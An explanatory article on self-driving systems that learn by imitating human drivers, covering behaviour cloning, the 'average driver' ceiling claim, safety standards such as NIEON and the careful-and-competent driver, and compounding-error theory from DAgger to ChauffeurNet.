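# Self-driving systems trained on ordinary human driving, and the limits of imitating average drivers

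## How a car learns to drive from human drivers

Many self-driving systems learn by imitation. A person drives a car with cameras and other sensors, the car records the sensor data and the driver's actions, and engineers train a neural network to predict those actions from the data. When the predictions are good enough, the network drives the car. Researchers have built cars this way since about 1990, and the method is now used in some cars sold to the public. People often argue that such a system can drive no better than the people it copies.

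### Policies, demonstrations and behaviour cloning

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a car observes into what it does. In a car that learns by imitation, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. The network takes in sensor data and outputs a driving action. The action may be a steering angle for the current instant or a planned path, a series of positions for the car to occupy over the next few seconds. Simpler control software then follows the planned path.

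A *demonstration* is a recording of a human driving that serves as a training example. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a retrospective on the chip maker's driving research, describes demonstrations as "input-target pairs", each made up of an image of the road and the steering command the driver gave at that moment. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to label the images afterwards, because the driver's steering already provides the answer.

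*Behaviour cloning* means training a policy to predict what the human driver did next, and nothing else. Write $o_i$ for the observation in example $i$, $a_i$ for the action or path that the driver then took, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. Behaviour cloning searches for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i).$$

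The training loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative of this sum. It has no term for collisions or traffic law, so a swerve that nearly ended in a ditch counts as a right answer, like any other recorded action. Suppose 100 recorded drivers approach an amber light in situations the sensors cannot tell apart, and 70 drive through while 30 stop. A perfectly fitted policy gives driving through a probability of 0.7 and stopping a probability of 0.3.

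### One frame, from camera to loss

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA (2016) describe a network they trained to steer from one forward-facing camera. The network is simple enough to follow as it processes a single frame.

Suppose the human driver is taking a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres. The camera captures an image while the logging equipment reads the steering angle from the car's internal data network. The team stored steering as $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres, because $r$ becomes infinite on a straight road. Left turns are negative, so the target for this frame is −0.01. The image passes through a layer that normalises it, five convolutional layers that detect visual features, and three further layers that reduce those features to a single number. If that number is −0.006, the car would follow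 a radius of about 167 metres and run wide of the bend. The loss for the frame is the squared difference, $(-0.006 + 0.01)^2 = 0.000016$. An algorithm called back-propagation then calculates how much each of the network's roughly 250,000 weights contributed to the error, and adjusts each one so that the output moves towards −0.01.

Squared error is a special case of the probability formula above. If the policy's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output, the human's command is most probable exactly when the squared error is smallest. Similarly, for a policy that outputs whole paths, the loss is high when the policy gave a low probability to the path the human then drove.

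By 28 March 2016, the NVIDIA team had collected about 72 hours of driving from people it had asked to stay fully attentive "but otherwise drive as they usually do". At ten frames a second, that is at most 2.6 million images, and the team kept only those in which the driver was staying in a lane. Careful drivers rarely demonstrate a recovery, so a car trained only on these images would meet situations missing from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. The team therefore added images altered to look as if the car had drifted or turned away from the lane. For these, it calculated a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds, so the system learned partly from commands that no human driver had given.

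### Testing the policy, and who is responsible for it

In *open-loop testing*, the policy receives a recorded frame and outputs an action, which the tester compares with the human driver's. The next frame comes from the recording whatever the policy did, so a steering error doesn't change what the policy sees next. In *closed-loop testing*, the policy drives, on a road or in a simulator, and each action changes what it observes next. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, likens open-loop simulation to "stepping into a video replay" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Waymo wants simulated traffic that reacts when its car brakes or swerves.

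The NVIDIA simulator fell between the two. It redrew each frame of a recorded video to show the road from where the network's steering had taken the car, so steering errors could build up, but other vehicles moved only as recorded. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator logged an intervention, counted six seconds as human driving and put the car back. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore gave a score of 90% autonomy. Bojarski and colleagues report that on a typical real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, that would mean about one takeover every five minutes.

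A closed-loop simulator also makes *reinforcement learning* practical, in which the policy learns by trial and error. The policy acts, a program scores the result with a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The reward might rise with progress along the route and fall sharply after a collision. Training doesn't use human actions as the right answers. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that this often takes millions of interactions, that trial and error on real roads is unsafe, and that a single number is a crude summary of safety, comfort and legality.

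The consequences of a policy's mistakes on the road depend on whether a human is there to catch them. The industry grades automation in levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 or *supervised system* steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human must watch and correct it at all times. A Level 4 or *driverless system* drives within set limits, such as one city, with no human in the car responsible for driving. Tesla sells its customers a supervised system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Waymo's robotaxis are driverless. According to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Tesla was also running unsupervised robotaxis in six US cities by July 2026. The distinction matters when safety records are used as evidence, because a supervised system's record reflects both the policy and the person correcting it.

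### From ALVINN to FSD 12

Histories of the field usually start with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the road centre. It then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the network on a human's driving but had not yet done so.

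Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes training a network "on-the-fly" while a person drove a van at about 4 miles per hour, with the current camera image as input and the person's steering as the target. After five minutes of training, the network could drive stretches of the road it had never encountered, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Pomerleau had already noticed that good human driving gives the network few examples of recovering from mistakes, so he shifted each image sideways to create 14 more, with the steering corrected to match. NVIDIA's 2016 system used much the same idea with a far larger network and far more data.

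Most companies meanwhile used what became the industry's standard design, with separate software for perceiving the scene, predicting what others will do, planning and control. The planner is largely a body of hand-written rules. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) traces this design to the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 robot-car competition. The paper, from the London company Wayve, describes such planners as brittle and argues for learning the whole task from data.

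Tesla made the best-known switch from hand-written driving code to learning from human drivers. In August 2023, chief executive Elon Musk demonstrated version 12 of FSD in a live stream. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports him saying that version 11 contained over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 "basically none of that". Version 12 had no code for slowing at speed bumps or giving cyclists room; it had learned from video of Tesla drivers. Musk added that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving, so the choice of drivers to copy mattered from the start. The release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* describe a slightly narrower change, in which a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced the code for driving on city streets.

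### Who relies on imitation now

Imitation remains the usual starting point. *Raw2Drive*, a paper by Yang, Jia and colleagues for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, calls it "the mainstream paradigm in both academia and industry". Companies differ considerably in how much they add to it.

Of the companies that have published details, comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems, stays closest to imitation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's driving policy is trained on real human driving, with no hand-coded driving rules. The training goes a step beyond plain behaviour cloning because it takes place in a simulator that responds to the policy's own actions. One version of the simulator re-projects recorded images to the car's new position, and the other uses a *world model*, a network that generates what the camera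 would record next.

Tesla now trains its driving system with rewards as well as imitation. The April 2026 release notes reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) mention an upgrade to "the Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" of training, and the June notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026) repeat the line. That line does not explain what the stage rewards or how far the resulting policy departs from the human data.

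Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on manual driving data, but that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. It trains its policy by reinforcement learning in simulation. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving from the road, and engineers turn those events into training examples of better behaviour. On the car, a separate validation layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo has a commercial interest in presenting this as necessary, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) records its criticism of competitors who rely on a single end-to-end network. Waabi, another robotaxi developer, also trains in simulation. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waabi gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, which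 measures how closely the vehicle's driving there matches its driving on real roads.

None of these four companies presents plain behaviour cloning as the whole of its training. Xu and colleagues similarly describe imitation in their survey as a "policy bootstrapper": a policy learns normal driving well through imitation, and reinforcement learning can then refine it.

### The ceiling claim

People who build these systems have long worried about copying humans. Hawke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a learned driver might start with human supervision but have difficulty exceeding human performance. The stronger *ceiling claim* is that a system trained only to copy drivers cannot drive better than they do. The argument for it has three premises.

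1. The policy reproduces what drivers do. This premise carries the step from the training objective to the policy's behaviour: bringing down the loss produces a policy whose choices match the recorded ones, mistakes included.
2. The policy does so when it drives by itself. A match with recordings is an open-loop result. This premise extends it to the closed loop, where the policy's own actions determine what it observes next.
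3. Nothing in the training lifts the policy above the drivers. This premise turns "about as well as they do" into "no better than they do", by ruling out any source of improvement in the choice of demonstrations, in the way the network combines them, or in added rewards.
4. Therefore the policy drives at best as they do.

The conclusion compares the policy with "they", which could mean the best of the recorded drivers, a typical one, or all of them as a group.

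## What "the average driver" means

People usually state the ceiling claim by saying that a network that copies average drivers will itself be an average driver. "The average driver" can refer to an average of the actions drivers take, the combined crash rate of everyone on the road, or a typical driver near the middle of the population. Regulators use a different standard, the careful and competent driver. A network can match one of these and fall well short of another, so the claim is hard to assess until the speaker says which one they mean.

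### The average action

Suppose a crate has fallen into the middle of a wide lane. Half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of it and half pass 1.5 metres to the right, in situations the sensors cannot tell apart. Count left as negative, and let $m$ be the sideways position that the network outputs. If engineers train the network on squared error, as NVIDIA did in 2016, its average loss is

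$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m+1.5)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(m-1.5)^2 = m^2+2.25.$$

The loss is smallest at $m=0$, where the crate is. Passing on the left, as half the drivers did, gives a loss of 4.5, twice the loss for hitting the crate. More data of the same kind would not help, because squared error is always smallest at the mean of the recorded actions. If 70% of drivers went left, the mean would be 0.6 metres left of centre, and a car 1.8 metres wide would still hit the crate.

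Averaging causes a similar problem at the amber light from the previous section if the system's output is a rate of braking. Suppose the 70 drivers who go through hold their speed and the other 30 brake at 3 m/s², so the mean is 0.9 m/s². If they are travelling at 15 metres per second and start braking 40 metres before the line, the 30 stop in time. A car braking at the mean rate would cross the line at about 12 metres per second, later than the drivers who held their speed and with a greater chance of meeting a red light.

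This problem is unrelated to the drivers' skill. Every driver in the crate example passed the crate safely, but the network learned to do something none of them did. The ceiling claim's first premise, that the policy reproduces what drivers do, is false for such a network, and the error makes the policy worse than the drivers it learned from.

The remedy is to let the network output more than one path. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, describe both the obstacle problem and a network built at General Motors to avoid it. The network outputs $K$ candidate paths. Each has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a width $\sigma_k$, and together they form a mixture of bell curves. If $y$ is the path the human drove and $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve at $y$, the loss for one example is

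$$-\ln\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)\right].$$

In the crate example, suppose the mixture has two curves centred 1.5 metres to either side of the crate, each with a weight of 0.5 and a width of 0.2 metres. Their combined height at the human's position is about 1, so the loss is about 0. The best single bell curve is centred on the crate and has a width of 1.5 metres. Its height at the human's position is 0.16, so the loss is 1.8. Training therefore favours the mixture, which gives the path into the crate a probability of almost zero.

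The car can still follow only one path, so Glassner and colleagues' system takes the centre of the curve with the largest weight. Averaging the candidates at this stage would again steer the car into the crate. Their full system, which also gave extra weight to difficult training examples, drove for more than ten hours in a highway simulator without a collision. The simulator had no junctions, so it tested only some of the choices on which drivers differ. Taking the most likely path also means that if 70% of drivers do something, the car does it every time.

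### The average crash rate and the typical driver

The average crash rate is the number of crashes in a driving population divided by the number of miles it drove. Those miles include the ones people drove drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. An invented example shows how much a few bad miles can matter. Suppose attentive drivers have 1 crash per million miles, and that drivers are impaired or distracted on 5% of all miles, with a crash rate 20 times as high. The average, in crashes per million miles, is

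$$0.95\times 1+0.05\times 20=1.95.$$

Just over half of the crashes happen on 5% of the miles. A self-driving system with 1.2 crashes per million miles would crash 38% less often than this average, but 20% more often than an attentive human.

The inputs are invented, but the total is plausible. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, cite an estimate of about 2 police-reported crashes per million miles in the United States. Developers know that the average driver is a lenient standard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a self-driving system must at least match human crash statistics, but that this is not enough because illegal and careless driving contributes so much to those statistics. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human*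 raises the same objection to comparing Waymo's fleet with the average driver.

Whether the typical driver is safer than average depends on who drives the bad miles. Suppose everyone in the invented population drives the same distance. If 5% of drivers are always impaired or distracted and the rest never are, then 95% of drivers have a crash rate of 1, well below the average of 1.95. But if every driver is distracted 5% of the time, every driver has a crash rate of 1.95, so the typical driver is exactly as dangerous as average, even though the typical mile is safer.

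Crashes are too rare for crash records alone to easily show which picture is closer to the truth. At 2 crashes per million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has a crash about once in 40 years. Researchers have therefore put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars and recorded months of ordinary driving, in what are called naturalistic driving studies. The recordings show what drivers were doing just before a crash and how they drive the rest of the time.

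One large American study recorded more than 3,500 people for several months, according to the AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018). *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) used the study's recordings of 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. That count excludes another 628 events that the AAA Foundation report describes as low-risk tyre strikes. Dingus, Guo and colleagues compared the crashes with stretches of driving in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober, which they called "model driving".

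Distraction doubled the risk of a crash relative to model driving and was a factor in 68.3% of crashes, according to passages quoted by Likelier, a website of risk statistics. If drivers are distracted for a share $p$ of their driving and attentive otherwise, distraction should be present in $2p/(1+p)$ of crashes. Setting this equal to 0.683 gives a $p$ of about 0.52. This rough estimate ignores every other risk factor, but it suggests that drivers were distracted for about half of their driving time. A small minority of drivers could not account for that much distraction. It would raise the average crash rate to about 1.5 times the attentive rate, and most of that increase would apply to the typical driver too.

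Driving well above the speed limit is rarer but much more dangerous. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) reports that it multiplied crash risk by about 13. At that ratio, each 1% of miles driven this way raises the average crash rate by 12% of the rate for attentive driving. Impairment is harder to measure from official records. Owens and colleagues note that US government statistics attribute only 1–2% of crashes to drowsy driving, while many studies suggest a far larger share.

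Mild risk therefore seems to be widespread in the real population, with severe risks concentrated in a smaller share of the driving. If a minority of drivers does most of that dangerous driving, the typical driver is safer than the average crash rate suggests, but still not attentive. A policy trained on all this driving won't necessarily have the same crash rate as the population, because lapses that differ from driver to driver may partly cancel out in training.

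### The attentive reference driver

One way round the problem is to compare a self-driving system with a computer model of a driver who never looks away. Waymo's researchers built such a model and named it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which someone has to brake or swerve urgently to avoid a collision. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that, unlike an average human, the model is never distracted or tired. Scanlon and colleagues state that no such driver exists in the human population.

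The model's response to a conflict has two parts, and the first is a delay. If an oncoming car begins to turn left across the driver's path, a driver who expected it to wait needs a moment to accept that it won't. Researchers mark by hand when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete. A statistical model uses the time between the two to predict how long an attentive human would take to respond. Waymo fitted the statistical model to recordings of real drivers whose eyes were on the road.

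The second part of the model is the manoeuvre. Braking increases by 30 m/s² every second, to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which would stop a car travelling at 45 miles per hour in about 27 metres. At that speed, every half-second of delay adds 10 metres, so a small difference in response time can decide whether there is a collision. The researchers also simulated braking combined with a swerve to either side, within limits taken mostly from human near-crashes.

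To test the model, Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who the client was (Waymo) or why it wanted the reconstructions. The researchers then left out vehicles unlike Waymo's minivan and roads outside Waymo's service, including any with a speed limit above 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes, in which the simulated Waymo car could take the place of 91 different drivers.

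In 52 of these simulations, the Waymo car replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the conflict. It never made that move, and there was no collision. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. Three of those collisions were unavoidable because another vehicle hit it from behind. In 20 more, it avoided the danger early, without any urgent action. That left 16 conflicts for comparing its reactions with NIEON's.

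| Result in the 16 conflicts | NIEON | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoided | 10 | 12 |
| Collision with a lower injury risk than the original | 5 | 4 |
| Collision with no reduction in injury risk | 1 | 0 |
| Reduction in total risk of serious injury | 84% | 93% |

NIEON's six collisions all involved another vehicle turning left across its path. Waymo's system did better mainly because it responded earlier; in three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. A lead of two collisions in 16 is small, and the more important result is that Waymo's system had the lower injury risk in all six cases. Every author worked for Waymo and the simulations ran on its platform, although the team assumed pessimistic delays in the software. Waymo released the study in 2022, and the engineering society SAE published it, with the same figures, as a paper by Scanlon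 and colleagues in April 2026.

A more basic limit is that NIEON measures only emergency reactions. The model takes over once a conflict has begun, at the speed and position Waymo's system had already reached. It therefore benefits from Waymo's earlier caution, but in one case Waymo's speed put NIEON at a disadvantage. The Waymo car approached the junction at the speed limit, slightly faster than the original human driver, and NIEON's collision carried a slightly higher injury risk than the original crash. Much of good driving is avoiding emergencies in the first place, as the Waymo car did when it avoided 20 of the crashes without urgent action.

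Waymo has since worked with Delft University of Technology to develop ReD, short for Reference Driver, a model that covers some of this earlier behaviour (Waymo, 2026). ReD keeps updating its predictions of what other road users will do, and chooses its manoeuvres as the situation develops. It can also slow down before a possible danger becomes a conflict. Waymo calls it a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver", which is close to the wording that lawmakers use.

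### The careful and competent driver in law

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for judging self-driving vehicles. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the draft, gives the Act's two aims for these principles. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with these vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns total harm on the roads, so it is closer than the first to a comparison with the average crash rate.

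The Law Commissions, the official bodies that reviewed the law beforehand, had considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and something safer than the average human driver. The people they consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else.

The government regards "careful and competent" as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted, or skilled but sometimes careless. Some respondents to an earlier consultation thought it too low for machines. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would go beyond the international one and delay the vehicles' introduction. In its draft, it therefore asks only that the vehicles be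 as safe as careful and competent drivers. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for responses.

The draft lists behaviours that an examiner could test, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions, but it does not turn this standard into a crash rate. The government expects vehicles that behave this way to make the roads safer overall, but a vehicle could pass such a test and still crash too often in situations the test left out. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

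Draft UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, uses nearly the same phrase. It requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, "as a general concept". The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will be adopted and take effect in late January 2027.

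The phrase leaves manufacturers considerable room for interpretation. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). They could use a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours. A later proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs adds that neither approach should be considered better by default. Manufacturers could therefore use NIEON as part of their case, but a model that covers only emergency reactions could not show that a vehicle is careful.

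Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* objects to the standard because human driving killed more than 40,000 people in 2023, and calls for a tenfold improvement instead. That figure includes deaths caused by drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a poor measure of how safe a careful and competent driver is. Still, the standard lacks an agreed crash rate for careful drivers, so a manufacturer can show that its vehicles crash less often than the average driver without showing how they compare with the drivers named in the law.

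## Why a system that copies drivers can drive worse than they do

A policy can predict what human drivers do almost perfectly and still drive badly. This is a gap in the ceiling claim, whose second premise depends on the assumption that a policy matching recordings of human driving will drive the same way when it is in control. In the recordings, the human's skill keeps the car in ordinary situations: near the middle of its lane, at a sensible speed, with a safe gap ahead. Once the policy is in control, its errors can take the car into situations that careful drivers rarely enter, a problem called distribution shift.

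### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive. The reasoning is short. Suppose a policy makes $T$ decisions, each a choice from a fixed set of actions, and that in the situations a human driver meets, its choice differs from the human's with an average probability of $\varepsilon$. Give each decision a cost between 0 for good driving and 1 for bad driving. Until the policy first departs from the human's choice, the car is exactly where the human would have taken it. The probability that the policy departs at some point during the drive is at most $\varepsilon T$, the sum of the probabilities at each step. After that, the training results say nothing about how it will behave, so in the worst case all $T$ decisions are bad. Writing $J$ for the expected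 total cost, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^*$ for the human, this gives

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T\times T=J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2.$$

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes $T=600$ decisions in a minute. If it differs from the human once in a thousand decisions, $\varepsilon=0.001$, and the chance that it departs from the human's driving within that minute is at most 0.6. Up to 600 bad decisions can follow, so the expected number of extra bad decisions is at most $0.6 \times 600 = 360$, or 36 seconds of bad driving. If each error affected only the decision in which it occurred, the expected number would be $\varepsilon T=0.6$, or 0.06 seconds. An open-loop test that measures only $\varepsilon$ gives the same result in both cases.

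The bound describes the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost really does grow with $T^2$ on some tasks. A car reaches the full 360 only if all its errors come at the very start of the minute. If the errors are spread evenly and the car never recovers from the first one, the expected number of bad decisions is

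$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 149,$$

which is still about 15 seconds. On drives longer than 100 seconds, $\varepsilon T$ is greater than 1, and the bound no longer rules out anything, because it exceeds the cost of driving badly all the way.

How bad things get in practice depends mostly on whether the car can recover. Let $u$ be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the human takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

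$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

If a human needs two seconds to bring a drifting car back to the centre of its lane, $u$ is about 20, and the bound for the minute is 12 bad decisions instead of 360. If the wrong action puts the car in front of a lorry, $u$ may be close to $T$ and the improvement disappears. However, $\varepsilon$ here is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. A policy trained only on good human driving may have an error rate of 0.001 in the middle of the lane and a far higher one with two wheels on the verge.

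### Asking the human what to do next

To remedy this, Ross and colleagues collect training examples in the situations the policy reaches, a method they call DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

1. A human drives, and engineers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The human labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
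4. Engineers add the labelled examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep whichever policy performs best in validation.

If one policy drifts towards the verge, the next has examples of how to steer back. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy has an extra cost of about $uT\varepsilon_N$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error rate that any single policy could achieve across the situations met in all the rounds. The cost therefore grows in proportion to $T$ when the human can recover quickly from the policy's mistakes.

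One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space and a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple policy learned to copy it from a shrunken image of the screen, updating the steering five times a second. Adding more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and gave no examples of recovery. DAgger added about 1,000 examples from one lap in each round. The kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

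A car can fall off the track in a game without harming anyone, but on a public road it would have to approach a stationary lorry too fast before a human could label that situation. A sensible safety driver would take over well before the most instructive moment. The labelling is also awkward because people have to indicate how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning in simulated traffic, states that developers cannot gather this experience of failure on public roads.

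One alternative is to disturb the human's driving and record the corrections. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that adding random noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions supplies the necessary examples without repeatedly questioning the expert. In a real car, this would mean nudging the steering while someone drives, which is safe only if the nudges are small. Training in a simulator, as comma.ai does, avoids this danger.

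### ChauffeurNet and the parked car

Waymo's researchers supplied the missing situations in another way, by altering the recordings. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples of real driving, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. Instead of using camera images, separate software gave the network a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and the surrounding vehicles, so the network did not have to learn to recognise a car. It then produced a planned path.

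The network, trained by behaviour cloning alone, could follow lanes and stop at red lights and stop signs. But on a narrow street with a parked car, it sometimes got stuck behind the car or hit it, even though there was room to pass.

Bansal and colleagues then altered recorded paths. They moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees at the midpoint, and fitted a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, which the human drivers had not done. The researchers also added terms to the training loss that penalised any overlap between the car's predicted position and other objects or off-road ground. To give these penalties more influence, they ignored the imitation loss for a random half of the examples.

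The simulation tests compared five versions of the network, using 20 variations of each situation. Four of the five, including the pure clone, hit the parked car about half the time. The final version, which had all the changes, hit it in 10% of the tests, though some tests began at such a high speed that even a perfect driver might not have managed to pass. When the tests began with the car off-centre and pointing the wrong way on a bend, the pure clone never recovered. The version that added only altered paths recovered in half of the cases, and the final version recovered in all of them.

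Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples. The pure clone predicted the human drivers' paths more closely than the final version did, even though the clone drove worse. This result contradicts the ceiling claim's second premise. The final version later drove a real car through turns and stop signs, although the team still considered conventional planning software somewhat better.

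### Later theory: better for words, worse for steering

The $T^2$ bound treats $\varepsilon$ as a fixed number, but a longer demonstration contains more training examples, and more examples usually reduce the error rate. Foster, Block and Misra used this idea in 2024 to show that behaviour cloning can do much better than the bound suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that a longer task may not worsen performance if training maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, as behaviour cloning normally does.

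A rough calculation shows why. With $n$ demonstrations of $T$ decisions each, the policy has $nT$ examples. Suppose that the same weights handle every decision and that the error rate falls in proportion to the number of examples, so $\varepsilon=c/(nT)$, where $c$ depends on how hard the driver is to copy. The bound then becomes

$$\varepsilon T^2=\frac{cT}{n}.$$

If the drive doubles from one minute to two, $\varepsilon$ halves to 0.0005 and the bound rises from 360 to 720. With a fixed error rate, it would have risen to 1,440. If the cost of a whole drive is at most 1, because all that counts is whether the car crashed, the bound is $\varepsilon T=c/n$, which doesn't depend on the length of the drive.

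One of the two assumptions behind this more hopeful result is that the network can represent the expert's policy. A car with poorer sensors or slower reactions than the expert may not meet this condition. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case, in which the learner may be unable to "walk on a tightrope" as well as the expert.

The other assumption is that the network can match the expert under a strict measure of error that treats any difference between two actions as a complete mismatch. That is reasonable when the actions are words or chess moves, but not when they are steering commands. If the human's command is −0.01 and the network's is −0.00999, the measure counts an error, even though no passenger would notice the difference. By that standard, almost any policy would be wrong at almost every step. Ross and Bagnell's bound has the same weakness, so neither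 result is very informative about a network that outputs an exact steering angle.

Simchowitz and colleagues studied such continuous actions directly and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They considered naturally stable systems, in which the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself, and an expert whose behaviour is smooth and predictable. They proved that even then, on some tasks, the error of any equally smooth and simple imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a car made ten decisions a second and a position error of 1 millimetre grew by 5% at each one, the error would reach 13 centimetres after ten seconds and 17 metres after twenty.

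The idea behind the proof can be illustrated with two cars that respond differently to the steering wheel. Each has its own driver, whose habits keep that car steady but would make the other one swerve. The policy has too few demonstrations to determine which car it is in. Leaving the wheel alone would be safe in both cars but would fail to copy either driver. Whatever the compromise, small errors will grow in at least one of the cars.

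Some policies avoid this result, including those that use *action chunking*, which commit to several actions before taking in new observations, and diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in stages. Simple behaviour cloning can also succeed if the demonstrations are varied enough to cover the situations around the expert's usual path. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated an especially difficult system from their proof, a policy trained on squared error built up large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Because the system was stable, taking no action eventually worked better than every learned policy.

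These results describe worst cases and don't predict how far a real car will drift. The proof applies only when the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, but engineers know very well how a car responds to steering and can build that knowledge into the control software. They are much less certain how other road users will respond. Chunking also delays a car's reactions in traffic. A car that makes ten decisions a second and commits to eight at a time drives for 0.8 seconds without reacting to anything.

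### Braking because the car was already braking

A policy can also do well in open-loop tests for the wrong reason. Suppose a driver brakes three times in a minute. A policy could predict the driver's action every tenth of a second by repeating the previous one, without using the camera. It would be wrong only when the driver presses or releases the pedal, which is 6 of 600 predictions, or 1%. If that policy controlled a moving car, it would never brake, because it would have no earlier braking to repeat.

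De Haan and colleagues described this problem in 2019 and called it *causal confusion*. Qu and colleagues summarise it as the policy responding to things that accompany the expert's action instead of the things that cause it. For example, a driver brakes because a traffic light turns red, but in the recording, the fact that the car was already braking predicts the next action at least as well as the light does. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to predict the driver's actions accurately, which doesn't favour the true cause over anything else that predicts them equally well.

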